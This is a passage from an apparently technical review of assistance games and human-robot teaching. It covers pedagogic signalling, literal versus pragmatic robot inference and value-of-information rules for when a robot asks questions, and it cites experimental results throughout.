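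Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round is exactly optimal under two conditions. First, after H2's reasoning, no action can be best for two different goals. Second, after any signalling action, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call a game that meets both conditions action-separable.

The first condition implies that the teacher's first action identifies her goal, so the robot has no uncertainty left after one move, and the pair then play as a fully informed team. The second implies that the first move loses nothing relative to such a team. No pair of policies can beat a fully informed team, so theirs is optimal for the whole game, however long it lasts, and neither player can gain by switching policies.

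The algorithm checks both conditions and either lists which actions signal which goals or reports that the game doesn't meet them. The number of steps is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to one player times the number available to the other, so a game with ten goals and twenty actions per player would take on the order of 4,000 steps.

The conditions rule out many ordinary tasks. The office-supplies example fails the second condition, because the human gives up 0.02 to make one staple and one paperclip. Any game with more goals than human actions fails the first, because two goals would have to share a signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave these partial signals to future work.

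The results are computed beliefs for the two shapes, without human participants. Across a range of priors, R1's belief levels off at 2b / (1 + b) as the assumed human becomes more rational, while R3's approaches 1. If the prior is moderate, R3's belief can rise substantially even when the human isn't perfectly rational. By the paper's formulas, with a prior of 0.3 and β_R at 1, a side block raises R3's belief to 0.66 if the human's β is 2, and to 0.93 if it is 5.

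### Computing solutions for larger games

Most games need planning over several turns, and the coordinator from the earlier section then has too many rules to consider. Malik and colleagues remove the rules from the search. A plan for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each human action. The human knows her goal, so she can work out what each of her actions is worth under that plan, and the algorithm needs to consider only the best one:

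V_plan(s) = r(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V_next(a_H)(s′)

Here s includes her goal, and next(a_H) is the plan the robot follows after seeing a_H. Malik and colleagues prove that this never discards the optimal policy. To model a person who makes mistakes, a designer can replace the maximum with an average weighted by her choice probabilities. These probabilities can come from noisy rationality or any other model in which they depend on the value of each action.

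With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, but the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A literal human who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread, and one who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients. If she prepares bread, a robot that was initially undecided assigns the sandwich a probability of only 0.6. In the cooperative solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Two players can prepare four portions in two turns and a sandwich needs only three, so waiting need not delay the meal.

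Malik and colleagues also paired simulated humans with robots that had the wrong model of them. The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe out of four. Both robots assume that the human makes no mistakes.

| Human | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 38% |

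The robot's success depended heavily on whether the human taught, but hardly at all on whether the robot expected teaching. Expecting noise mattered more for the literal robot. A literal robot that allowed for mistakes succeeded 75% of the time with either pedagogic human and 48% of the time with the noisy literal human.

In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. They had two turns to make an assigned recipe, one of two to five possibilities, and needed the robot's help to do it. The pragmatic robot did significantly better only when there were five possible recipes. Over all the trials, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although ten participants preferred the pragmatic robot. The researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not. This should have reduced mismatches,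 but many participants said they had acted much the same with both.

### Fitting the human model to recorded players

An assistant with a good model of what people do doesn't need to find an equilibrium. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues fix a model of the human and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. Fixing this model turns the game into an ordinary POMDP.

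The assistant's task is to help someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each action is scored by the progress it makes, so a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs at each location, what the human will do next, how good the position is and which actions look promising. The program then uses these estimates to simulate possible continuations before it chooses an action. The part of the network that predicts the human's next action is a response model, learned from simulated games.

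The researchers compared eight models of the human, three of which appear below. To train the models that learned from data, they recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of these sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
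| Reinforcement learning, approximating noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Actual people | – | 80% |

Noisy rationality predicted people very badly, and assistants trained with the two models that only maximised reward performed worst overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model, and in simulation their assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated the experienced helper built 3%.

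Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of these assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating one at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When the AssistanceZero assistant made a wall too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. It had learned to apply a small correction to the whole wall, although nobody had derived a pedagogic equilibrium for it.

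This method depends on recordings of people doing the same task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies a similar approach to conversation, where goals are descriptions in ordinary language.

The assistant in that 2026 paper plans with a user model that is deliberately different from the simulated user it is tested with. Fisac and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, assumed a perfect match between the model and the user.

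### When the human isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to interpret a pedagogic human literally or a literal human as pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If the robot sees the person on the pavement, a literal robot concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, is certain of it.

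Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two rules are equally likely, and that a shortcut over the grass is worth 5 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The average payoffs are then:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 2 | 2 |

The literal robot always takes the shortcut, because even a one-third chance of earning 5 is worth the risk. The pragmatic robot avoids the shortcut whenever a literal human happens to use the pavement.

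Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players share the payoff, the pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than the literal robot with a pedagogic human. The proof compares both pairs with a third, in which both players are literal. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, because the pedagogic human's teaching is meant to help that robot. The literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to her.

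The pragmatic robot is at least as good as the literal robot when the human is pedagogic, so the better choice depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, compared with the literal robot, the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 with people who teach and loses 0.75 with people who don't, so it is better on average if more than 60% of people teach.

Data from real people strengthen the objection. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment by Ho and others, in which 60 people walked through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the walker two points, so there were eight possible rules. One group earned points only for their own walk. The other group knew that a learner would see their walk, and they also received the points the learner later earned. With people who were just walking, the pragmatic robot inferred the rules significantly less accurately than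 the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who tried to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the robot a mixture of the two models made no difference here, although it had worked well in Peltola and colleagues' word searches.

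They add that a model can predict people better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. Their numerical proof depends on the robot having a wrong prior. It treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the worse model's error happens to compensate for this. A more general reason to expect the problem is that a model can gain accuracy by predicting details unrelated to the goal, such as which of two equally good routes someone prefers.

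The literal assumption can also lead to errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she values the two nearly equally. The general effect of such errors is uncertain. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small bias in behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies assumptions under which the error grows only in proportion to the error in the human model.

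Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, however accurate its model of her is, and so leaves her more control over the outcome. Their own building task is a good place to check this. Suppose the robot's prior matches how often people want each shape. The pairs then build the right one this often:

| Share of people who want the low shape | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, literal human |
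| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 55% |

This is the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved. In the first row, the pragmatic robot is better on average if more than one person in seven teaches. In the second row, it is better only if more than 78% teach, and in the grid experiment 70% of people fitted the pedagogic model.

The reply is right about control, because the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever the human does. Someone who wants the low shape can't get it, even if she knows exactly how the robot works. This also limits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should build simpler robots and help people to teach them. That would have worked in the cooking simulations, where the literal robot did as well as the pragmatic one with a pedagogic human, but nobody can teach the literal robot in the building task.

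However, control is what a person could achieve if she knew the convention, and the objection was about people who don't know it. If someone wants the tall shape but starts at the side, as half of literal humans would, the robot wrongly infers with certainty that she wants the low shape, and she gets that one.

The human's control also depends on the robot treating her as nearly infallible. With a prior of 0.01, β_R at 1 and a human β of 5, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape only to 0.019, slightly less than the literal limit of 0.020. Her β would have to be about 270 for the belief to reach one half. If a designer assumes a value that high, the human can get either shape from any prior, but a single misplaced block will also decide what the robot builds.

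The pragmatic robot's errors are at least easier to learn from. A person who gets the wrong shape can try the other block next time, which will work. Lazarski and Fisac didn't test whether people discover this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because participants in Malik and colleagues' pilot study mostly acted the same way with both robots.

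## Choosing what to ask by predicting the answer

In the building task, the literal robot had only one block to go on, and for some priors no block could get the human the low shape. A robot that could ask which shape she wanted wouldn't have to rely on the block. But asking interrupts her, and she may misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. A learner can weigh this up beforehand by applying its response model to questions it hasn't asked yet:

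1. List some candidate questions.
2. Predict how likely each answer is under each possible goal.
3. Compute the belief that each answer would leave.
4. Compare the expected gain from the answers with the cost of asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into two formulas. The value of a belief b is what the learner can expect if it takes the best action under that belief:

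V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

The sum runs over the possible goals θ, and U(θ, a) is what action a is worth if the goal is θ. The value of information of a question q is the expected rise in V:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

This sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y. P(y | q, b) is the response model's probability for that answer, averaged over the goals. The learner subtracts the penalty for asking each question from its value of information and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, the learner acts instead of asking.

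Many learners maximise information gain instead, which is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q, b) · H(b_y)

Information gain doesn't require utilities, so it suits a learner whose designer doesn't yet know what the answers will be used for. For the same reason, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* points out, information gain can give a high score to a question irrelevant to the task.

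### When an answer is worth having

Suppose a robot is laying the table and is 70% sure that the owner wants the everyday plates (goal A) rather than the good ones (goal B). The right plates score 1, the wrong ones score 0, and asking the owner first subtracts 0.05. If the robot lays the everyday plates without asking, its expected score is 0.70.

| | She answers correctly 90% of the time | She answers correctly 60% of the time |
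| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that she says A | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Belief in A after she says A | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Belief in A after she says B | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Information gain | 0.46 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Expected value of asking, minus the cost | 0.85 | 0.65 |

In the first column, the robot should do whatever she says, so it will be right 90% of the time, and asking is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. In the second column, A is still the better choice even if she says B, so the robot would choose the everyday plates whatever she said. The question is therefore worthless, although its information gain is slightly above zero. Asking is better than not asking only if she answers correctly more than 75% of the time.

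These figures assume that the robot knows how reliable she is. If it believes she is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it will ask, do as she says, and end up with 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is less than it would have got without asking. If it instead underestimates a reliable owner, it will act at once and lose 0.15.

A perfect answer would raise the expected value here from 0.70 to 1, so no question can add more than 0.30. If asking would lower the value by more than that, the robot could skip the whole calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people use this maximum gain, known as expected regret, to decide whether to ask for clarification. On this account, they ask when their best action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything.

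Whether the robot should ask depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. If the right plates were worth 10, the robot should ask even an owner who is right only 71% of the time. A robot that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would ignore the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with language models that had to guess an animal, worth 1, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all their tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

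An answer can also be valuable because it grants permission. The formula in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore tracks what the user has authorised as well as what the agent believes.

The procedure looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. Suppose the robot can ask the 60% owner three different questions about the plates, and her mistakes are independent. It takes three answers of B to change the robot's choice. If the robot stops at the first answer that isn't B, the questions raise its chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.72. They aren't worth asking at 0.05 each. They are at 0.01, because the robot asks 1.68 questions on average, which takes about 0.017 from the gain of 0.02. But a robot that looks one question ahead will never ask the first, because a single answer can't change its choice. The tiger game had the same structure, since the contestant needed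 two growls before opening a door.

### How much one answer can tell

Suppose the owner keeps the teapot on one of 16 shelves, and the robot considers them all equally likely. If it asks whether the teapot is on the lower eight, either answer rules out half the shelves and gives the robot one bit. If it asks whether the teapot is on the lowest two, a yes gives it three bits but comes only one time in eight. A no rules out just two shelves and gives it 0.19 bits, so the question gives 0.54 bits on average.

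If the learner expects a yes to a yes-or-no question with probability m, a yes gives it −log₂(m) bits and a no gives it −log₂(1 − m) bits. The expected gain is the entropy of the answer, which is at most one bit and reaches that maximum only when m = 1/2. No rule for choosing questions can raise the expected gain above one bit, because the learner has to choose without knowing the answer. Unreliable answers reduce the gain further. A question with K possible answers can yield up to log₂(K) bits on average.

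A teacher knows the answer before she chooses what to say. If the teapot is on the lowest shelf, she can tell the robot that it's on one of the lowest two, which gives the robot three bits for certain. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) applies this to comparisons. The learner's uncertainty is a region of possible reward functions, and each comparison cuts the region in two and discards one side. The best a learner can do is cut the region in half, but a teacher can always discard at least half, and often more, by cutting close to the true reward function and keeping the side that contains it.

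In their simulations, a learner that chose its own comparisons needed about 1.6 rounds per dimension of the reward function to reach a given accuracy, while a learner with an ideal teacher needed about 0.8. For 20 dimensions, that is about 32 rounds against 16. The ideal teacher always knew what the learner believed, but real teachers often don't. The next section covers how a learner can correct a teacher who is mistaken about its beliefs.

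### Questions that people can answer

The question about the lower eight shelves is best because it divides the possibilities evenly. But an even split isn't enough if the teacher can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate. The user is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, so the robot asks whether she would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Her true answer would rule out half the range, but she can't see the difference between the two speeds.

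Questions like this came from an earlier rule called volume removal. After an answer y, but before Bayes' rule rescales the belief, the total weight left on the goals is P(y | q, b). Volume removal picks the question that is expected to remove the most weight:

expected weight removed = 1 − Σ P(y | q, b)²

Under this rule, a question scores highest when the robot considers all answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options therefore gets the highest possible score. The robot learns nothing from the answer, because the user picks at random whatever her goal is. Every possible goal loses the same share of its weight, and rescaling the weights restores the robot's original belief. The researchers argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on a more useful one.

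Information gain avoids the problem. It can be rewritten as

IG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her goal. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the teacher can give easily. The table compares the two rules when the learner is evenly split between two possible goals and offers one option that suits each goal.

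| How often she picks the option that suits her goal | Expected weight removed | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.12 bits |
| 50% (identical options) | 0.50 | 0 bits |

An easy question is thus worth about six hard ones, and volume removal can't tell them apart.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rules on 15 people in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. In all three settings, participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish. In the two simulations, participants then saw the behaviour learned from each set of answers and preferred the one based on information gain.

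A designer can also let people answer that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer using the smallest difference a person can perceive. At the setting they used in simulation, a user shown identical options says "about equal" 46% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers under either rule when this answer was available, but the machine still learned faster with information gain.

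Before each question in the simulations, the program chose the best of 500,000 randomly generated pairs, without planning the rest of the series. The loss from not planning ahead is limited because information gain has diminishing returns. By the bound in the paper, a series chosen this way is at least 95% as informative as the best possible series if it has about three times as many questions.

Diminishing returns also give a rule for stopping. If each question has a cost, the learner should stop when the cost of the best remaining question exceeds its information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a longer series of questions would not be worthwhile at that point either, provided the series is fixed in advance. A learner that decides after each answer whether to continue can occasionally do slightly better, because a surprising answer may leave it less certain than before and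 make the next question more informative.

Their method depends on knowing which questions a person finds easy, and they assume that everyone answers according to the same noisy-rational formula. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) changes the response model so that any rule for choosing questions can use the new model without requiring more effort from the person.

### Actions that work as questions

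A learner can also ask by doing something and watching the reaction, as the robot did when it swept dust under the rug in front of its owner. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a simulated self-driving car that tests whether another driver is paying attention. It can edge into the other driver's lane, brake in front of them, or creep forward at an intersection. An attentive driver responds to these moves and a distracted one may not, but the two look much the same if the car just stays in its lane.

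The car's reward for each step is

H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · r_goal

The first two terms measure what the car learned from the driver's reaction. The last term covers the car's own driving, including avoiding collisions, and the researchers set its weight λ by experiment. To predict a reaction, the car assumes that the driver knows its next few moves and chooses the best response. The researchers inferred what drivers value from people's behaviour in a simulator, then reduced the importance of avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, updates its belief about the driver using noisy rationality, and plans again.

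Eight people drove in a simulator with this car and with one that only observed. They either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The probing car identified their state more accurately in both cases. It also adjusted to what it learned. If the driver didn't react, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or reversed from the intersection to make room for them, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres.

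A spoken question usually imposes about the same burden whatever the answer is. But when a car brakes in front of a driver to test whether she is attentive, it does little harm if she is and possibly a great deal if she isn't. The car therefore has to average the harm over its estimated probabilities that she is attentive or distracted, and the expected harm of braking rises with the estimated probability that she is distracted.

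Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether drivers accept being probed. A later simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) keeps their assumption that probing doesn't change the driver's style. The section after next covers learners whose questions change the teacher, including some that choose questions to get the answer they want.

### Asking, waiting and acting

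A robot that has just dropped an object can try again, ask someone what went wrong, or check its own sensors. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, assign costs to these choices. The right repair costs 1. The wrong one costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start over. A question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

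acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since asking leads to an average penalty of 5.4 and acting to 7.0. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because its average penalty is then 3.0 instead of 4.8. The average penalties are equal when p, the robot's probability of being right, is 0.588. If the question itself carried a penalty of 6, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.24, and if that penalty were 10, it should never ask.

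Checking a sensor can be better than either. Pathak and Krishna simulated failures with known causes and measured how well programs could identify the cause from different data. When an object had slipped from the gripper, programs that used camera images were right at most 55% of the time, while one that used the robot's force measurements was right 99% of the time. With that accuracy, acting would cost about 1.1 plus the cost of reading the sensor.

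Pathak and Krishna then let small open models that process images and text choose whether to ask. The models' stated confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, and they asked about as often when the cost of a question quadrupled. When they asked, a single answer from the scripted program that stood in for the person raised their accuracy to between 70% and 81%, roughly the program's own reliability. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a designer should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

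The robot can also learn what the teacher wants by acting first, if the teacher will correct a mistake. Suppose the owner always notices the wrong plates, and correcting the mistake reduces the value of the outcome by k. Acting at once is then worth 1 − 0.3k. With the 90% owner, asking first is worth 0.95 − 0.1k, since the robot will still sometimes need a correction. The robot should therefore ask first only if k is above 0.25. *Rational Clarification* includes this possibility in its calculation, and a question often gave its assistant no advantage over acting and being corrected.

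The learner may do better to ask later. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. People interrupted in the middle worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious. Suppose the owner is on the phone and a question would lower the value of asking by 0.20. Asking the 90% owner is then worth 0.70, no more than acting at once. If waiting until she hangs up lowers the value by 0.05 and the question then lowers it by another 0.05, waiting is worth 0.80. Waiting has other drawbacks too. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a study of household robots designed to test whether people have more trouble recalling what they were doing when the questions come after a task.

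A learner can sometimes work on something else while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks that all depend on one person. The agent can search for missing information itself, which takes its own time but leaves her free to help with the other tasks, or it can take up her time by asking and do other work until she answers.

### Effort, expertise and patience

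In the formulas so far, the designer supplies the cost of a question. Part of that cost could be estimated from response times. In the drift-diffusion model, a person deciding between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this model to explain why people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a version of the drift-diffusion model reduces to the usual noisy-choice model if one ignores response times. The same assumptions can therefore be used to predict both what a person will answer and how long she will take.

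If μ is the difference in reward between the options, a is the threshold, and P is the chance that she picks the better option, the average time she spends deciding is

(a / μ) · (2P − 1)

When a = 1, a question she answers correctly 95% of the time takes 0.61 units of time, and one she answers correctly 70% of the time takes 0.94. So the easier question gives six times as much information in about two-thirds of the time, not counting the time she needs to look at the options.

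Well-chosen questions can also save effort by replacing other kinds of teaching. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people rated the physical demand of comparing options at 3.8 and that of guiding a robot's arm by hand at 31.7. The comparisons didn't measurably increase mental workload. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing questions actively instead of at random saved 545 questions, or about 18 hours of a person's time. The relative saving was larger when answers were noisier.

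Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also predict how useful a person's help will be. Their robot explores tunnels and similar places, and a supervisor can show it where to go when it gets stuck. A neural network estimates how much progress the robot would make with and without help. They trained it using simulated supervisors based on 27 real ones, with separate models for novices and experts. The robot mostly asks for help when the network predicts little progress without it and a lot with it.

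Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot while checking the labels of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help; in another, it asked whenever it had been stuck or made no progress for a set time; and in the other, it used the learned rule.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
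| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests for help | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot could have made some of this progress without help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without a supervisor. Help added an average of 7.7 m². The learned rule didn't increase people's trust in the robot, perhaps because under the fixed rule the robot asked for help when it had visibly stopped.

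A teacher's patience is limited, so asking one question can mean giving up a later one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an assistant a budget of interruptions, and measures the burden of its questions by how often it asks and by how readable and well justified each question is. Suppose the owner will put up with one more question today. Asking about the plates has a net benefit of 0.15. If there is a 60% chance that a question worth 0.30 will come up later, saving the question is worth 0.18 on average, so the robot should guess about the plates.

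If several people could answer, the learner can also choose whom to ask. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers people's mood and fatigue when making this choice, and tests the approach with simulated fatigue that worsens their performance by 2% or 4%.

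## Correcting what the teacher believes about the learner

When a robot asks its owner where the spoon goes, she may conclude that it already knows where the fork goes and skip the fork in her next lesson. Teachers often draw such conclusions from what a learner does, whether or not anyone designed the learner to convey them.

Thomaz and Breazeal had 18 people train their simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards. Participants could attach a reward to a particular object, such as a bowl, but the learning algorithm ignored which object they chose. Many people tried this at first and stopped when it didn't seem to work. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on. Several said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even though the robot didn't react to it immediately. Their beliefs about the robot had become more accurate, but only later in training, when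 rewards are less useful to this kind of algorithm.

### Showing the teacher what the learner expects

A learner that predicts its teacher's next move can show her the prediction. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, did this with a robot learning to sort objects into bins. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot uses a noisy-rational response model to predict which bin she will put it in, and looks at that bin. The speed of the movement shows how confident it is:

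v = v_max · P(predicted action)

If the robot gives the yellow bin a probability of 0.9, it turns towards the bin at 90% of full speed, and at 0.4 it turns at 40%. The teacher doesn't have to stop and test the robot, because each example she gives also tests what it has learned so far.

Huang and colleagues first simulated teachers who were wrong about the learner in different ways. If the learner had started with an unexpected prior, its feedback helped teachers choose better examples. If the learner lacked a feature that the sorting rule depended on, no examples could teach it the rule, but its feedback let teachers notice this. Without feedback, they greatly overestimated how much it had learned.

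They then ran an online study with 87 people and another with a real robot. Feedback could improve people's estimates of what the learner understood, change how they taught and make the learner more accurate. The real robot's gaze worked better when people knew what it meant. Otherwise, some took it as an acknowledgement or assumed the robot needed to look there. A learner that relies on a signal therefore has to predict how the teacher will interpret it, and a short explanation beforehand may help more than a better signal.

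Speed can also show uncertainty about the learner's own actions. The agent that slows down when unsure, mentioned at the beginning, comes from Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*. In one version, the time between steps is

T = θ_f + (θ_s − θ_f) · H

Here θ_f is the shortest interval between steps, θ_s is the longest, and H is the entropy of the agent's belief about which action is best, measured with natural logarithms. Peng and colleagues tried extremes of 0.5 and 2 seconds in preliminary tests. With those values, an agent that is 95% sure which of two actions is right takes a step every 0.8 seconds, and one that is evenly split takes a step every 1.5 seconds. In a study with 60 people, varying the interval this way drew more explicit feedback where the agent was uncertain.

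A robot's reactions can influence the demonstrations people give it as well as the rewards. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) found that a robot's feedback changed how people performed the movements they were teaching it.

### Questions that reveal what the learner knows

A slow learner shows that it is unsure, but the teacher still has to guess what it is unsure about. A question can show this more specifically, but it can also be more misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack the dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. To find out, it might ask its teacher to choose between a low path that ends at the stack and a high path that leaves the dishes somewhere else. The robot will learn a lot about height from her answer. But because one option doesn't stack the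 dishes, she may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where they go.

To avoid this, the robot needs a model of how she interprets its questions. Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as z, which contains the average and the standard deviation of each feature of the behaviour it would now choose. They assume that people expect the options in a question to have a similar average and spread:

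P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each feature across the options in the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path scores 0 for stacking the dishes and 1 for failing to, and that the owner thinks it equally likely that the robot knows where the dishes go (average 0, standard deviation 0) or has no idea (average 0.5, standard deviation 0.5). The question above has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it lowers her belief that the robot knows from 0.50 to 0.38. Three such questions lower it to 0.18. If both options had stacked the dishes and differed only in height, three questions would have raised it to 0.82.

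The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ · b_H(z*)

where z* is what it has really learned, b_H(z*) is the belief in z* that it expects the owner to have after the question, and λ is a weight set by the designer. Information gain shrinks as the robot learns, so over time the second term decides more of the choices, and the questions increasingly resemble demonstrations of what the robot can do.

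An online survey of 50 people supported the model of interpretation. After watching a few questions chosen to be revealing, respondents could tell which preferences the robot was unsure about. In simulation, the human learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only for information gain than from random ones, and choosing questions only to be revealing didn't make the robot learn faster than random questions did. The combined rule performed well on both measures.

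Ten people then taught a real robot to stack dishes and could stop once they thought it was ready, with a limit of 12 questions. The robot typically understood the task after two to four questions. With the combined rule, people stopped after about six. With questions chosen only for information gain, they answered all 12 because they were never confident that it had learned. In a second task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this with the combined rule, but with the information-gain rule they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned correctly.

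This is a large practical benefit, though the group was small. The robot also never checks its model of the owner's beliefs. It predicts what she will conclude from its questions, but doesn't revise that prediction if she behaves as though she concluded something else.

### Inferring a false belief from the teaching

A teacher's choice of lesson is evidence of what she thinks the learner already knows. If she keeps explaining the fork, she probably thinks the robot is confused about it. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed a learner that uses this evidence in a card game. They worried that a robot's statements often sound too certain. "Reds belong in pile 1" suggests that the robot has understood the rule, when it may still be unsure whether the rule is about red cards or diamonds. They therefore had the learner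 begin each statement with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

A learner built and tested in 2026 has to discover a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each of which has three values. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and allow green cards in either. There are 24 possible rules of this kind. In each round, the teacher places a card and the learner makes a statement. The teacher tries to end the session when she thinks the learner knows the rule, but the session continues if it doesn't.

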